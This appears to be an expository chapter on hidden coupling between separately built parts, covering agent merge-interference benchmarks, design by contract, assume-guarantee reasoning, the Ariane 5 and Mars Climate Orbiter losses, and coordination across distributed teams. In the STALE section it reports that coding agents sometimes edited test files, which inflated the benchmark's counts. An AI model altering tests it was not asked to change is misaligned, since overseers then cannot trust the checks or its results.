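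Co-change can also reveal links between code and plain English. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) examines plugins for Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits programs). Many contain "skills", folders that can combine scripts with text files. Of 13,587 pull requests (changes proposed for review) involving skill files, 1,908 changed a script and a text file in the same skill. A compiler wouldn't detect that a script no longer matches its written instructions, so the change history is one of the few places where this kind of link is visible.

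The history contains only links that somebody acted on, perhaps after something broke. A question that a decomposer splits for the first time has no history. An agency that repeats its bus calculation every year could build one by recording which answers it had to correct together.

### The price cache and the bulk update

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, look for hidden coupling by running the parts. In their benchmark, STALE, two workers, at least one of them a coding agent, start from the same code and each make a change without seeing the other's. Version-control software then merges the two patches, or sets of edits. It reports a conflict if the patches make incompatible edits to the same lines; otherwise the merge is clean. Because this check compares only text, a clean merge doesn't guarantee that the program works.

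Their main example is a program that reads and writes prices in a database. One worker adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price that the program looks up, so that it doesn't have to look it up again. This worker also modifies the existing update function to delete the copy whenever the price changes. Meanwhile, the other worker adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing them directly to the database. Both patches are correct, and they merge cleanly. Then this happens:

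1. The program looks up the price of item x. The database has 100, so the program returns 100 and keeps a copy in the cache.
2. Somebody uses the bulk update to lower the price in the database to 80.
3. The program looks up the price again, finds the copy in the cache, and returns 100.

The caching patch works if every price change goes through the existing update function, and the bulk update works if the database holds the only copy of each price. Both assumptions were true of the code the workers started from, so neither worker was careless, but each patch made the other worker's assumption false. A written contract could have required every update to clear the cache, but only if its author knew there would be a cache.

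To detect such failures, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each patch alone and on the merged code. Then they count the tests that fail on the merged code but on neither patch alone:

Δ_blind = |F_blind \ ∪F_i|

Here F_i is the set of tests that fail with patch *i* alone, and ∪F_i is all of those sets combined. F_blind is the set of tests that fail after the merge, called "blind" because the workers couldn't see each other's changes. The backslash means "leaving out", and the vertical bars mean "the number of". If one patch alone fails test 4, the other alone fails test 9, and the merged code fails tests 4, 9 and 12, the result is 1, because only test 12 is new. Any result above zero counts as interference. One bug can make several tests fail, so the result is not a count of bugs.

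The merged code contains exactly the patches that the researchers tested alone, so variation between an agent's attempts can't explain a new failure. But the method requires a working program to which each patch can be added separately. A question has no such starting point, and often no known answer to check the result against.

### One run in 834

Xia and colleagues searched for real cases in the history of Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. They took 685 accepted pull requests and formed 4,262 pairs in which both edited at least one of the same files. They kept the 417 pairs whose patches merged cleanly and whose tests worked on a common starting version. A coding agent then did both tasks in each pair separately, without seeing the human solutions.

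The first counts of interference were much too high, for two reasons. Agents sometimes edited the test files, which could prevent the benchmark's own tests from being applied consistently. The researchers had also tested each patch alone with only its own task's tests, but tested the merged code with both tasks' tests. If a patch alone broke one of the other task's tests, the failure showed up only after the merge and looked like interference. After the researchers discarded the agents' test edits and ran both sets of tests every time, interference remained in only one of 834 runs, with one newly failing test.

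The corrected measure may also have removed some real interference. Taken literally, the formula can count a test only if it passes with each patch alone, and most tests of a new feature fail without the patch that adds it. For example, a test might read a price, lower it with the bulk update, and read it again. This test would expose the outdated price, but the formula leaves it out because it fails with only the caching patch, when the bulk update doesn't exist yet. The figure of one in 834 is therefore better evidence that the combined patches rarely broke old features than that they rarely broke new ones.

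Xia and colleagues attribute the low figure to the source of the pairs. Django's developers and reviewers had already accepted both changes in each pair, and may have made them compatible along the way. In one pair, the first pull request changed what the function as_sql accepts, and the second added a method that calls it. They worked together because the first only added to what as_sql accepted. In the pairs that the researchers examined, the original human patches also merged without failing the tests. The agents wrote new patches, but for tasks that people had already reconciled. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment doesn't test it directly. If it's right, searching reviewed code is also a poor way to measure how often parallel work goes wrong.

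### Interference on purpose

Xia and colleagues also created conflicts deliberately. In the simplest version, an agent wrote short functions that called four helper functions, while a script changed one to four of those helpers. When the script renamed helpers or gave them a new required input, the number of failures always equaled the number of changed helpers. A message of about 130 tokens (roughly 100 words) describing the change reduced the average number of failures across all the versions from 2.50 to 0.04.

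They then did the same with 12 real helpers from Django. One of these, phone2numeric, converts the letters in a phone number to digits. The script renames it phone_to_numeric, while the agent, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5, writes a function that removes spaces and hyphens from a phone number before converting it. The agent's function calls phone2numeric because that is the name in the code the agent can see. The function works on its own and the patches merge cleanly, but the merged program stops with an error because the old name no longer exists.

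Each helper underwent three kinds of change (a new name, a new required input, or a different form of output), with three attempts at each, for a total of 108 runs. Interference occurred in 105 of them (97 percent). For these tasks, Xia and colleagues counted a run as interference if the agent's function passed its tests alone but failed them after a clean merge, so the formula's problem with new features doesn't affect the result.

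When the agent received a message describing the other change, 89 of the 108 runs (82 percent) succeeded. Of the runs that merged cleanly, 93 percent succeeded, so about 12 of the 19 failures were ordinary merge conflicts. Some of these happened because the agent read that a helper needed a new input and edited the helper itself. Such conflicts are a nuisance, but the version-control software reports them.

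The experiment shows that the failure can happen in real code and that information about the other change usually prevents it. The 97 percent doesn't measure how often parallel work fails in practice, because the script always made a breaking change and the agent always had to use the helper that the script had changed. An agent that can't see a new name has little chance of guessing it. To find out how common the failure is, researchers would need records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

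The messages succeeded, but this result also has a limit, since the researchers generated each message from a completed change and the description was therefore full and accurate. A worker in the middle of a task may have only a plan or an unfinished patch to describe, and STALE doesn't test such messages.

### Failures that need three parts

STALE's experiments deal with pairs, but Xia and colleagues point out that some failures might appear only when three or more changes are combined, even though any two of them are compatible. Suppose a bus depot's grid connection can supply 5 megawatts, and separate workers plan new chargers, a new workshop and electric heating, each of which needs 2 megawatts. The connection can supply any two of these projects, but all three together need 6 megawatts.

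Checking every pair of projects would find no problem. Checking larger groups quickly takes more work; ten parts make 45 pairs but 120 groups of three. Testing all the projects together would reveal the overload at the depot, but someone would still have to work out that it took three of them to cause it.

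## What an interface contract states and when local checks add up

The three depot projects would have been safe if somebody had divided the 5 megawatts among them beforehand. If each worker may plan for at most 1.6 megawatts, each can check their own plan without seeing the other two, and any three plans that pass will need at most 4.8 megawatts. A limit like this is a simple interface contract, a written statement of what a part may assume and what it must deliver. Here the workers don't have to assume anything about each other. Most contracts are harder to write, because most parts work properly only if other parts do too.

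### Obligations and benefits

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, borrowed the idea from business contracts, in which one party's obligation is usually the other's benefit. In Meyer (1992), *Applying "Design by Contract"*, a customer in Paris hires a courier. The customer must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but need not deal with packages that are too big, too heavy or not paid for.

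In software, the two parties are a function and the code that calls it. Here is a contract for a function that changes a price in the program with the price cache, written roughly in Eiffel's style:

```
set_price (item, new_price)
    require
        new_price >= 0
    do
        write new_price to the database
        delete any cached copy of the item's price
    ensure
        the item's price in the database = new_price

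invariant
    every cached price = the price in the database
```

The condition after "require" is the precondition, which the caller must meet. The condition after "ensure" is the postcondition, which the function must meet in return. The invariant applies to the whole module. It must hold when the module starts work and after every call from outside, though a function may break it briefly while running, as set_price does between its two steps.

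Meyer regarded any breach of a contract as a bug, and the contract shows where the bug is. If the caller passes a price of −5, the bug is in the caller, and the function doesn't have to meet its side of the contract. If the caller passes 80 and the database still holds 100 afterwards, the bug is in the function. Programmers who know this can leave out duplicate checks. Many textbooks recommended the opposite, "defensive programming", in which every module checks everything in case the others haven't. Meyer objected that the extra checks add code, which can itself go wrong. Under his rule, either the caller makes sure that the price isn't negative or the function deals with negative prices, but never both.

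Meyer also had a "No Hidden Clauses" rule, under which a caller who meets the stated conditions is entitled to the result and nobody may add further conditions later. Hidden coupling amounts to such a clause. The invariant above would have exposed the clash between the cache and the bulk update, because every function that outside code can call has to preserve the invariant, and the bulk update doesn't. But only somebody who knew about the cache could have written that invariant.

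### What a contract can cover

Contracts differ in how much they cover. The table uses set_price again, with some clauses that its contract above leaves out.

| Level | What the contract settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Names and types | What to call the function and what kind of data to give it | It takes an item and a number |
| Behaviour | What result follows from what input | Afterwards, the database holds the new price |
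| Order in time | What must happen before, after or at the same time as what | Nobody reads the price between the two steps |
| Resource use | How much time, memory, power or money a part may use | It finishes within 10 milliseconds |

Many interface descriptions give only names and types. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) argue in *Contracts for System Design* that descriptions of parts for cars, aircraft and similar systems should also cover behaviour and matters such as timing and energy. They add that an interface often gives other teams too little information to build their own parts safely.

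An otherwise sound contract can fail because of the order in which events happen. Meyer's example is a queue with a limited number of places, whose precondition for adding an item is that the queue isn't full. A careful caller checks for a free place and then adds the item, which works if nothing else is running. But if several processors share the queue, another caller may take the last place between the check and the addition, and the call then fails even though the careful caller did what the contract asked. Meyer concluded that preconditions may need a different interpretation when programs run in parallel.

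### The same idea in mathematics

We can determine mathematically whether a set of contracts is good enough for the whole system. A behaviour is one possible combination of values for everything of interest in the system, or one possible history of those values. A part *M* is the set of behaviours it allows. If two parts work together, only the behaviours that both allow can happen, so *Pacti* (2023), which describes a tool for analysing contracts, defines the combination of two parts as the intersection of their sets.

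A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*). The assumption *A* is the set of behaviours in which the part's surroundings do what it needs, and the guarantee *G* is the set in which the part does what it should. *M* satisfies the contract if

*A* ∩ *M* ⊆ *G*

That is, every behaviour that *M* allows and that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. When the assumption fails, the part may do anything, so we can add to *G* every behaviour outside *A* without changing what the contract requires. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) calls the result the saturated form. For example, the guarantee "the package arrives within four hours" becomes "the package arrives within four hours, or the customer broke the conditions". With a saturated guarantee, *M* satisfies the contract exactly when *M* ⊆ *G*. The formulas below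 all use this form.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

*A*₂ ⊇ *A*₁ and *G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁

A courier who accepts packages of up to 6 kilograms and delivers within three hours can replace the one in Paris without giving any customer cause to complain. Meyer applied the same rule to what he called subcontracting, where a new version of a function replaces an old one. The new version may have a weaker precondition or a stronger postcondition, but not the reverse. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes refinement as capturing "substitutability".

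Composition gives the contract for two parts joined together:

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ (all behaviours outside *G*)

The joined parts keep both guarantees. They also need both assumptions, except where the guarantees already rule out behavior that would violate those assumptions. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) uses the same formulas in a version of the theory with computer-checked proofs.

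Given a contract for the whole system and one for the existing parts, an operation called the quotient gives the contract for the missing part. If the depot's chargers and workshop are certain to take 2 megawatts each, the quotient leaves 1 megawatt for the heating.

Now suppose the whole system must guarantee *G*_S whenever its surroundings meet the assumption *A*_S. Checking each of the *n* parts against its own contract is enough if

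*A*_S ∩ *G*₁ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ ⊆ *G*_S

Each part that passes its check stays within its own guarantee, and the joined system does only what all the parts allow, so it stays within every guarantee. Someone still has to verify this condition, but they can do so from the contracts alone. For the composed contract to refine the system's contract, the left-hand side must also lie within every part's assumption. Otherwise the system may use a part under conditions that part was not designed for.

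The fixed shares at the depot pass this test, because three loads of at most 1.6 megawatts can't exceed 5. But suppose each contract had instead guaranteed that the total would stay within 5 megawatts if the other two projects needed no more than 3 between them. A plan for 2 megawatts satisfies that contract. When all three projects go ahead with such plans, each worker's two neighbours need 4 megawatts, so all three assumptions are false and none of the contracts limits the total. The connection is overloaded even though every worker has kept the contract. The person who wrote the contracts could have discovered this before work began, since loads of 2, 2 and 2 megawatts satisfy all three saturated guarantees but add up to 6.

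### When two parts rely on each other

People who reason informally about contracts can easily miss such a gap, especially when each part guarantees what the other assumes. Suppose one part copies *x* to *y* and another copies *y* to *x*, where both values are 0 or 1. The first part's contract is "if *x* is 1, *y* is 1", and the second's is "if *y* is 1, *x* is 1". Both parts satisfy their contracts, but this doesn't prove that *x* and *y* are both 1, because the contracts also hold when both are 0.

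| *x* | *y* | Meets the first contract | Meets the second contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Two rows meet both contracts, and in one of them both values are 0, so the contracts establish only that *x* and *y* are equal. The tempting argument takes "*y* is 1" and "*x* is 1" as settled, but each part guarantees its value only under a condition. The composition formula avoids this mistake by producing an assumption that excludes the case *x* = *y* = 0, so something outside the two parts would have to prevent that case.

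Whether contracts that rely on each other add up can depend on what they say about time. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, consider two processes that repeatedly copy each other's variable, with both variables starting at 0. If each process guarantees that its variable will always be 0 provided that the other's always is, circular reasoning correctly shows that both stay at 0. The same processes also satisfy contracts in which each guarantees that its variable will eventually be 1 provided that the other's eventually is, but here circular reasoning fails because neither variable ever becomes 1.

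The two cases differ because "always 0" can fail only at a particular moment. One of the variables would have to change first, and the process that changed it would break its guarantee while its assumption still held. "Eventually 1" has no such moment, because a process that never sets its variable to 1 doesn't fail at any one time. Computer scientists call the first kind of requirement a safety property and the second a liveness property.

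Abadi and Lamport's repair, as they later put it, is to require that the guarantee stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. For safety properties, this allows a proof by induction. Both guarantees hold at the start. If both have held up to some step, each part's assumption has held up to that step, so both guarantees hold at the next step too. A plain "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee" is too weak for this proof, because a part can satisfy it even if its guarantee fails first, as long as its assumption fails later.

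The other repair is to order the parts so that none relies on a later one. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, prove that such a chain is safe. If the first part guarantees *h* whenever *f* holds, and the second guarantees *g* whenever *h* holds, the two together guarantee *g* whenever *f* holds. They also show that engineers can readily convert a proof that uses a sound circular rule into one that uses a chain, and vice versa. Parts can therefore rely on each other, as long as the argument has a starting point that doesn't depend on that mutual reliance.

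### Two routers with false interfaces

*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues, 2022) shows that a natural way of checking computer networks has this flaw. Routers send their neighbours information about routes, and each router keeps the best route it receives. To check a large network piece by piece, an engineer writes an interface for each router, describing the routes it may have once the network's routes have stopped changing. A program then checks each router, assuming that its neighbours' interfaces are correct.

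In their example, router *w* sends a route to *v*, which passes it to *d*, which passes it to *e*. Routers *v* and *d* also send routes to each other. By the time the route from *w* reaches *v*, it has a preference score of 100 and a tag that marks it as internal. Only tagged routes can get from *d* to *e*. Suppose the engineer mistakenly writes that *v* and *d* have only untagged routes with a score of 200:

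1. The program checks *v*, assuming that *d*'s interface is correct. A route from *d* with a score of 200 beats the one from *w* with 100, so *v* keeps an untagged route and passes.
2. The program checks *d*, assuming that *v*'s interface is correct. An untagged route with a score of 200 arrives from *v*, so *d* has one as well and passes.

The engineer concludes that *e* never gets a route from *w*. In the real network it does, and no route has a score of 200. Each false interface was supported only by the other.

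Checking *v* first, without using *d*'s interface, would expose the error. But in realistic networks routes travel in several directions at once, and there may be no workable order for the checks. Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues therefore used induction over time. Their tool, Timepiece, needs an interface that covers every step from the start, when *v* and *d* have no routes. The false interfaces fail immediately because they don't allow for having no route. If the engineer adds "or no route" to both, they fail one step later, when the real route from *w* reaches *v*.

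Timepiece verified a network of 2,000 routers in 2.37 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores. A tool that examined all the routers at once hadn't finished verifying a network of 80 after two hours. Local checks can save a lot of time, but the engineer has to write more detailed interfaces for the checks to be sound.

### Two answers with an "if"

Answers to subquestions can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose the transport agency wants to know whether it could run a bus every five minutes. One worker answers that many more people would take the bus if it ran that often. Another answers that the agency could afford to run it that often if many more people took it. Both may be right, but their answers fit a future with frequent buses and plenty of passengers no better than a future with neither, just as the two copying parts can both stay at 0. Somebody who combines the answers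 might overlook the second possibility and predict the first.

Putting the answers in order would repair this, but somebody has to establish one of them without using the other. A permanent grant that pays for frequent buses regardless of ridership would do that. A one-year grant might also be enough, by induction. It pays for the first year, and if each year of frequent buses attracts enough passengers to pay for the next, the service can continue.

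The circle is easy to see here because both workers stated their conditions. If they had reported only "passenger numbers will rise" and "the agency can afford it", the person combining the answers would have had no reason to suspect a circle.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had taken the unit almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function aligned it before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the extra running time allowed a quick restart if someone stopped the countdown late. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

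This function converted a number called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables for which such a conversion could fail. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four. They left out the horizontal bias and two others because they thought these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For the horizontal bias, that was true on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large to convert. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran the same software, followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data, and turned the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

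Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called this a "reuse specification error". In their view, the analysis behind the unprotected conversion was correct for Ariane 4, and the unacceptable part was that the code didn't state what it depended on. They proposed this precondition for the conversion:

```
require
    horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

Jézéquel and Meyer thought that stating the precondition would probably have prevented the crash. Testers could have switched on automatic precondition checking and might have caught the error, though checking during the flight would probably have taken too much computing time. Jézéquel and Meyer put most weight on reviewers, who would have checked each call against the precondition and found that Ariane 5's didn't meet it.

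Ken Garlington, who developed flight control software for military aircraft, disagreed. Garlington (1997) pointed out in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* that the proposed precondition was wrong. It applies to a number that is already an integer, but the failure happened while the software was converting a floating-point number (one that can have a fractional part) to an integer. It also sets no lower limit, although a large negative number would cause the same failure. If experts writing after the accident could make these mistakes, engineers who thought an excessive value was practically impossible might not have written a correct precondition, or any at all.

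Garlington's more serious objection is that the reviewers needed to know Ariane 5's trajectory to check whether the horizontal bias would stay below the maximum. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. A reviewer at the company that made the unit might therefore have had nothing to compare the limit with, and one at the main contractor might have shared the belief that the trajectory didn't matter.

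Jézéquel and Meyer replied that Garlington had read too much into their article. Jézéquel described its aims as much more modest, and Meyer wrote that after a failure one can usually think of many methods that could have prevented it. He said the article's point was that reusing software without a contract is folly. In an exchange between Meyer and Gillon (2000), Gillon objected that the engineers had reused a whole piece of equipment, not a software module. If so, a precondition deep inside the code would have been in the wrong place, because the people who chose the equipment would have been reading its specification.

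The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's findings partly support both sides. The board noted that the unit's specification didn't mention the operating limits its design imposed, and thought that stating them would have helped reveal the conflict with the trajectory. This supports Jézéquel and Meyer's general point. But a limit is useful only to someone who also knows the conditions the part will meet. In the notation above, the engineers needed both the unit's assumption *A* and a description *A*_S of an Ariane 5 flight, and the specification contained neither.

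The case for testing is stronger than the case for either document. Nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory, and simulations of the whole flight control system had used other software in its place. When investigators ran the unit's software with the trajectory of the actual flight, they reproduced the failure. Garlington has good grounds for saying that such a test would have found the error without any change to the code.

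### Mars Climate Orbiter

The contract for Mars Climate Orbiter did include the crucial fact, which was the unit of measurement. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes how the spacecraft fired small thrusters from time to time to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation. Each firing also changed the spacecraft's path slightly. Software on the ground calculated the thrust and wrote it to a file for the navigators. An interface specification fixed the file's format and required the values to be in newton-seconds.

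The ground software used pound-seconds instead. A force of one pound is 4.45 newtons, so when a firing delivered 44.5 newton-seconds, the file contained the number 10. The navigation software treated this as 10 newton-seconds and underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. The errors built up over a nine-month journey, on which the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The navigators had planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest. After it was lost on 23 September 1999, they calculated that it had come within 57 kilometres of the planet. It needed to stay at least 80 kilometres away to survive.

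In Meyer's terms, this was a breach of a postcondition, and therefore a bug in the ground software. The contract showed where the fault lay, but only after the spacecraft was lost. The board found that the software's developers and testers hadn't used the specification properly, and saw no sign that anyone had tested the software from end to end. It also listed poor communication and too few navigators among the contributing causes.

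The mission also shows that a breach in format is much easier to notice than a breach in units. For the first four months of the flight, the files had so many format errors that the navigators couldn't use them. The problem was obvious, and the project fixed it. The unit error was harder to see because a number in the wrong units looks like any other number. Within about a week of getting usable files, in April 1999, the navigators did notice that the data seemed to underestimate the thrusters' effect, but they tried to resolve this by e-mail instead of through the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies.

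They could have checked the numbers against the spacecraft's own calculations of its velocity changes, which used the correct units and were sent to Earth. The navigators didn't learn of these calculations until long after launch. The board thought an early comparison might have uncovered the problem.

### No contract, an incomplete one, or one that nobody checks

These cases call for different remedies, so it helps to keep them apart.

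| Failure | Example | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | The price cache and the bulk update, whose authors had no statement of what either could assume about the other | Running the merged program |
| Incomplete contract | Ariane 5, where the unit's specification left out its operating limits and the rocket's trajectory | Asking under what conditions the unit works, or testing it under the real ones |
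| Unchecked contract | Mars Climate Orbiter, where the specification required newton-seconds and the software delivered pound-seconds | Comparing the data with the specification |

Jézéquel and Meyer saw no contract in the Ariane code, although the unit as a whole had a specification with gaps. Benveniste and colleagues regard such gaps as a recurrent cause of trouble between manufacturers and their suppliers, particularly when the documents don't fully describe the conditions in which a part must work. Extra promises restrict the people who build the parts, as Parnas found with his Circular Shifter, so writing everything down is no solution. Under Hyrum's law, users may also come to rely on behaviour that even a careful contract leaves out.

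In the bus question, Branch B's contract was incomplete because its subquestion didn't specify which prices to use. Suppose the decomposer adds the words "in today's prices" and the worker includes inflation anyway. The total is still just as wrong, but a supervisor can now find the mistake by comparing B's answer with its subquestion, without seeing Branch A. A good contract turns a mismatch between two answers into an error in one of them. Someone still has to make the comparison, and the decomposer first has to realise that the choice of prices matters. On Ariane 5, the partners considered including the trajectory and agreed to leave it out.

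## Whether fixed interfaces let human teams stop communicating

People who find a gap in a contract can usually ask the other side what it meant. A stronger claim for interfaces is that good ones make such conversations unnecessary. Parnas's promise of independent work points that way, and Grinter, Herbsleb and Perry state the usual version in *The Geography of Coordination*. Once the designers of two components agree on the interface, each can design the inside of their own component "relatively independently", as long as both sides honour the agreement. If agreeing on the interface were enough, a decomposer could write good interfaces and then keep the workers apart without losing anything. Companies with teams in several countries have tried something close to this, and researchers have studied the results.

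### What Conway argued

The programmer Melvin Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that any organisation that designs a system will produce a design whose structure copies the organisation's communication structure. For instance, a transport agency whose purchasing and fuel departments rarely speak might well divide the bus question into Branches A and B, whether or not that is the best division. Conway submitted the paper in 1967 to the *Harvard Business Review*, which rejected it because, as he later recalled, he hadn't proved his thesis. The trade magazine *Datamation* published it in April 1968, and Brooks cited it in *The Mythical Man-Month* as "Conway's Law".

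People often shorten Conway's law to the observation that systems look like the organisations that build them, much as the contents page of Datamation (1968) did. Conway's paper also gave a reason. Two groups whose subsystems interact have to negotiate an interface, as Eight to Late's *On the relationship between systems and the organisations that build them* (2010) explains. Groups that can't talk can't negotiate one, so a given organisation can't produce some designs "because the necessary communication paths do not exist", a line quoted in Chidera's *How do committees invent?* (2022). Whoever organises the teams has therefore already made some design decisions, perhaps without realising it.

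Managers can use Conway's law as advice and give each team its own module, so that the teams have little to discuss. But Conway wrote that the need to communicate "depends on the system concept in effect at that time", so the right way to organise the teams changes whenever the design does. Herbsleb and Grinter (1999) remarked in *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code* that this part of Conway's paper had received very little attention in thirty years.

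The "mirroring hypothesis" predicts that a system's technical dependencies will match the ties between the people who build it. Softpanorama cites a Harvard Business School study that found strong evidence for it, with distributed teams tending to build more modular products. Colfer and Baldwin's review of the research found more support for the hypothesis within single firms than in open collaborative projects. But such a match can't settle whether teams may stop talking, because it shows who has ties to whom, not whether an interface has replaced those ties.

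### Two sites and a 40-step plan

Herbsleb and Grinter worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies. They studied a Lucent product that developers were building mainly at one site in Britain and one in Germany, and conducted 18 interviews. The company had divided the product so that no component was split between sites, and had a 40-step plan for putting the components together.

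The interface specifications were mainly diagrams showing the order of messages between parts of the program. They left out many essential details, such as the types of the messages and the assumptions about speed built into each part. While waiting for the other components, each group wrote simulators to stand in for them. A simulator behaves as its author expects the real component to behave, so the groups' tests didn't reveal that their expectations differed. The developers discovered the conflicts when they first tried to make the real components work together.

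In many other cases developers saw a conflict coming and agreed informally on a refinement to the specification, usually without writing it down. One developer had agreed with a colleague that the colleague's component would check all the data it sent. This was a sensible precondition in Meyer's sense, but the testers didn't know about it. They sent the developer's component bad data and filed a series of bug reports when it failed.

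Some of the most useful conversations were accidental. During a chat, two developers at the same site discovered they had contradictory assumptions about which circuit board would carry a certain chip. They sorted it out in a few minutes. Neither had known of any reason to contact the other, so a rule to ask when in doubt wouldn't have helped. Developers at different sites had few chats like this.

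Deliberate contact was also slow. One developer estimated that discussing a small change took an hour within one site, but across two sites it took a day if the change was trivial and several days or more if it wasn't. This improved after about half a dozen British developers went to work in Germany, often for months.

Herbsleb (2017), in *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination*, gives a broader measurement from Lucent's records. Tasks involving people at more than one site took about 2.5 times as long as tasks at a single site, and differences in task size didn't explain the gap. Distance had no direct effect in the statistical model, but tasks across sites involved more people, and the number of people strongly predicted how long a task would take. These tasks may have involved more people because developers didn't know who at the other site had the right expertise, so they first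 gave the work to someone without it. The figure therefore reflects the difficulty of finding the right person, and may have little to do with the quality of the interfaces.

### Components that worked and features that didn't line up

Grinter and colleagues interviewed 27 people in six Lucent organisations. One of these, code-named Delta, comes closest to a fair test of the claim about interfaces. It made a family of network products, developed each component at a single site, and relied on standards and clear interface specifications to connect the components.

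Much of this worked. Each site could use its own tools and procedures, which suited components as different as graphical software and specialised chips. Lucent had acquired some components by buying other companies, whose staff could carry on without retraining. An international telecommunications standard helped everyone keep to the same interfaces.

Features that needed several components were hard to coordinate until integration, because each component was developed separately. Delta began to experiment with teams that had members from all the components concerned, so that they could agree on a feature while still deciding what it should do.

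Testing caused a similar problem. One component, the manager, coordinated the others, and each site tested its own component with the manager. When something went wrong, nobody at the site understood the manager well enough to say why. Delta eventually moved these tests to one site, and experts on the other components travelled there when needed.

Another organisation, Gamma, handed work from one site to another at set stages. It had significant problems until both sites agreed on the meaning of phrases such as "system verification is ready". A handover condition written in ordinary English is also an interface, and two groups can agree to it while expecting different things.

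### Interfaces as walls

Distance can't explain everything, because similar problems occur when one team uses another's work through a programming interface. In *Sometimes You Need to See Through Walls*, de Souza, Redmiles and colleagues (2004) studied a 57-person project at a large American software company. They conducted 15 interviews, and one of them spent 11 weeks there. The project's server team offered services to its client team through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of functions that one component provides to others, together with their documentation.

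A software architect specified each API and presented it at a meeting of the people who would write, use and test it. The architect then supplied a dummy version so the client team could start at once. The dummy worked well early on, but later a programmer might get it to display a list of items, then try to open one and find nothing there.

The APIs changed despite the meetings, and one engineer described designing against a changing API as "a total moving target". The server team negotiated changes with the client team, but it sometimes announced a change without delivering it, which left the client team unable to work. Other teams that used the same API didn't always hear about changes.

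Managers tried pairing each person writing an API with someone who would use it. This failed, partly because the users didn't want to seem to be pressuring their counterparts. Some of the writers didn't know who their users were. Elsewhere, two teams that depended on the same component were doing overlapping work until an engineer on one team noticed and talked to the other.

In a companion report, *How a Good Software Practice Thwarts Collaboration* (2004), de Souza and colleagues argue that an API is necessarily incomplete. It fixes the form of a request, but its users sometimes need to know more about what happens inside. The report also describes a timing dilemma. Developers wanted to define each API early so that teams could work separately, but they could avoid changing it later only by waiting until they knew more.

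### Measuring who needs to talk to whom

Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, used project records to find out whether work goes better when people whose code is linked are also in touch. They calculated who needed to coordinate with whom by multiplying three tables of numbers:

CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ

TA shows how many times each developer changed each file. TD shows how many times each pair of files had changed in the same task. The raised T means that the table's rows and columns are swapped. The result, CR, has a number for each pair of developers. Suppose Ann has changed only the price cache, twice, and Ben has changed only the bulk update, three times. If those two files changed together in four earlier tasks, their number is 2 × 4 × 3 = 24. Any number above zero means the pair needs to coordinate.

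Congruence is the share of these pairs who do coordinate. If ten pairs need to and six do, congruence is 0.6. Cataldo and Herbsleb counted a pair as coordinating if they belonged to the same team or, in a separate measure, if they worked at the same site. For one project they also had records of who commented on the same task and who discussed it in online chat.

| | Data storage system | Software for cars |
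|---|---|---|
| Developers | 114 | 380 |
| Teams and sites | 8 teams at 3 sites | 37 teams at 8 sites |
| Period covered | 39 months | 65 months |
| Fall in a file's estimated probability of failure, from lowest to highest same-team congruence | 18.6 percent | 7.6 percent |
| Coordination needs per engineer per month | 27.2, of which 2.9 were new | 25.8, of which 5.3 were new |

Developers in both projects finished tasks faster when congruence was higher. Cataldo and Herbsleb started with a model of completion time that included experience, task size and other factors. Adding the same-team and same-site measures improved the model's explanatory power (adjusted R²) by 6 percent for the storage project and 14 percent for the car project. Each measure had a fairly small effect, but together they ranked second among the factors that shortened tasks in the storage project and third in the car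 project, behind experience.

The same-team measure is high when linked work stays inside one team, so it supports careful division into modules at least as much as talking across teams. The chat and comment records are better evidence that talking across teams helps. In the storage project, higher congruence on those measures also went with faster work and fewer failures. These are correlations, and a task might have both more discussion and fewer defects because it was well run.

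Interfaces were a poor guide to who needed to coordinate. Cataldo, Herbsleb and Carley had found earlier that records of which files changed together predicted the need to coordinate better than the calls and data passed between files.

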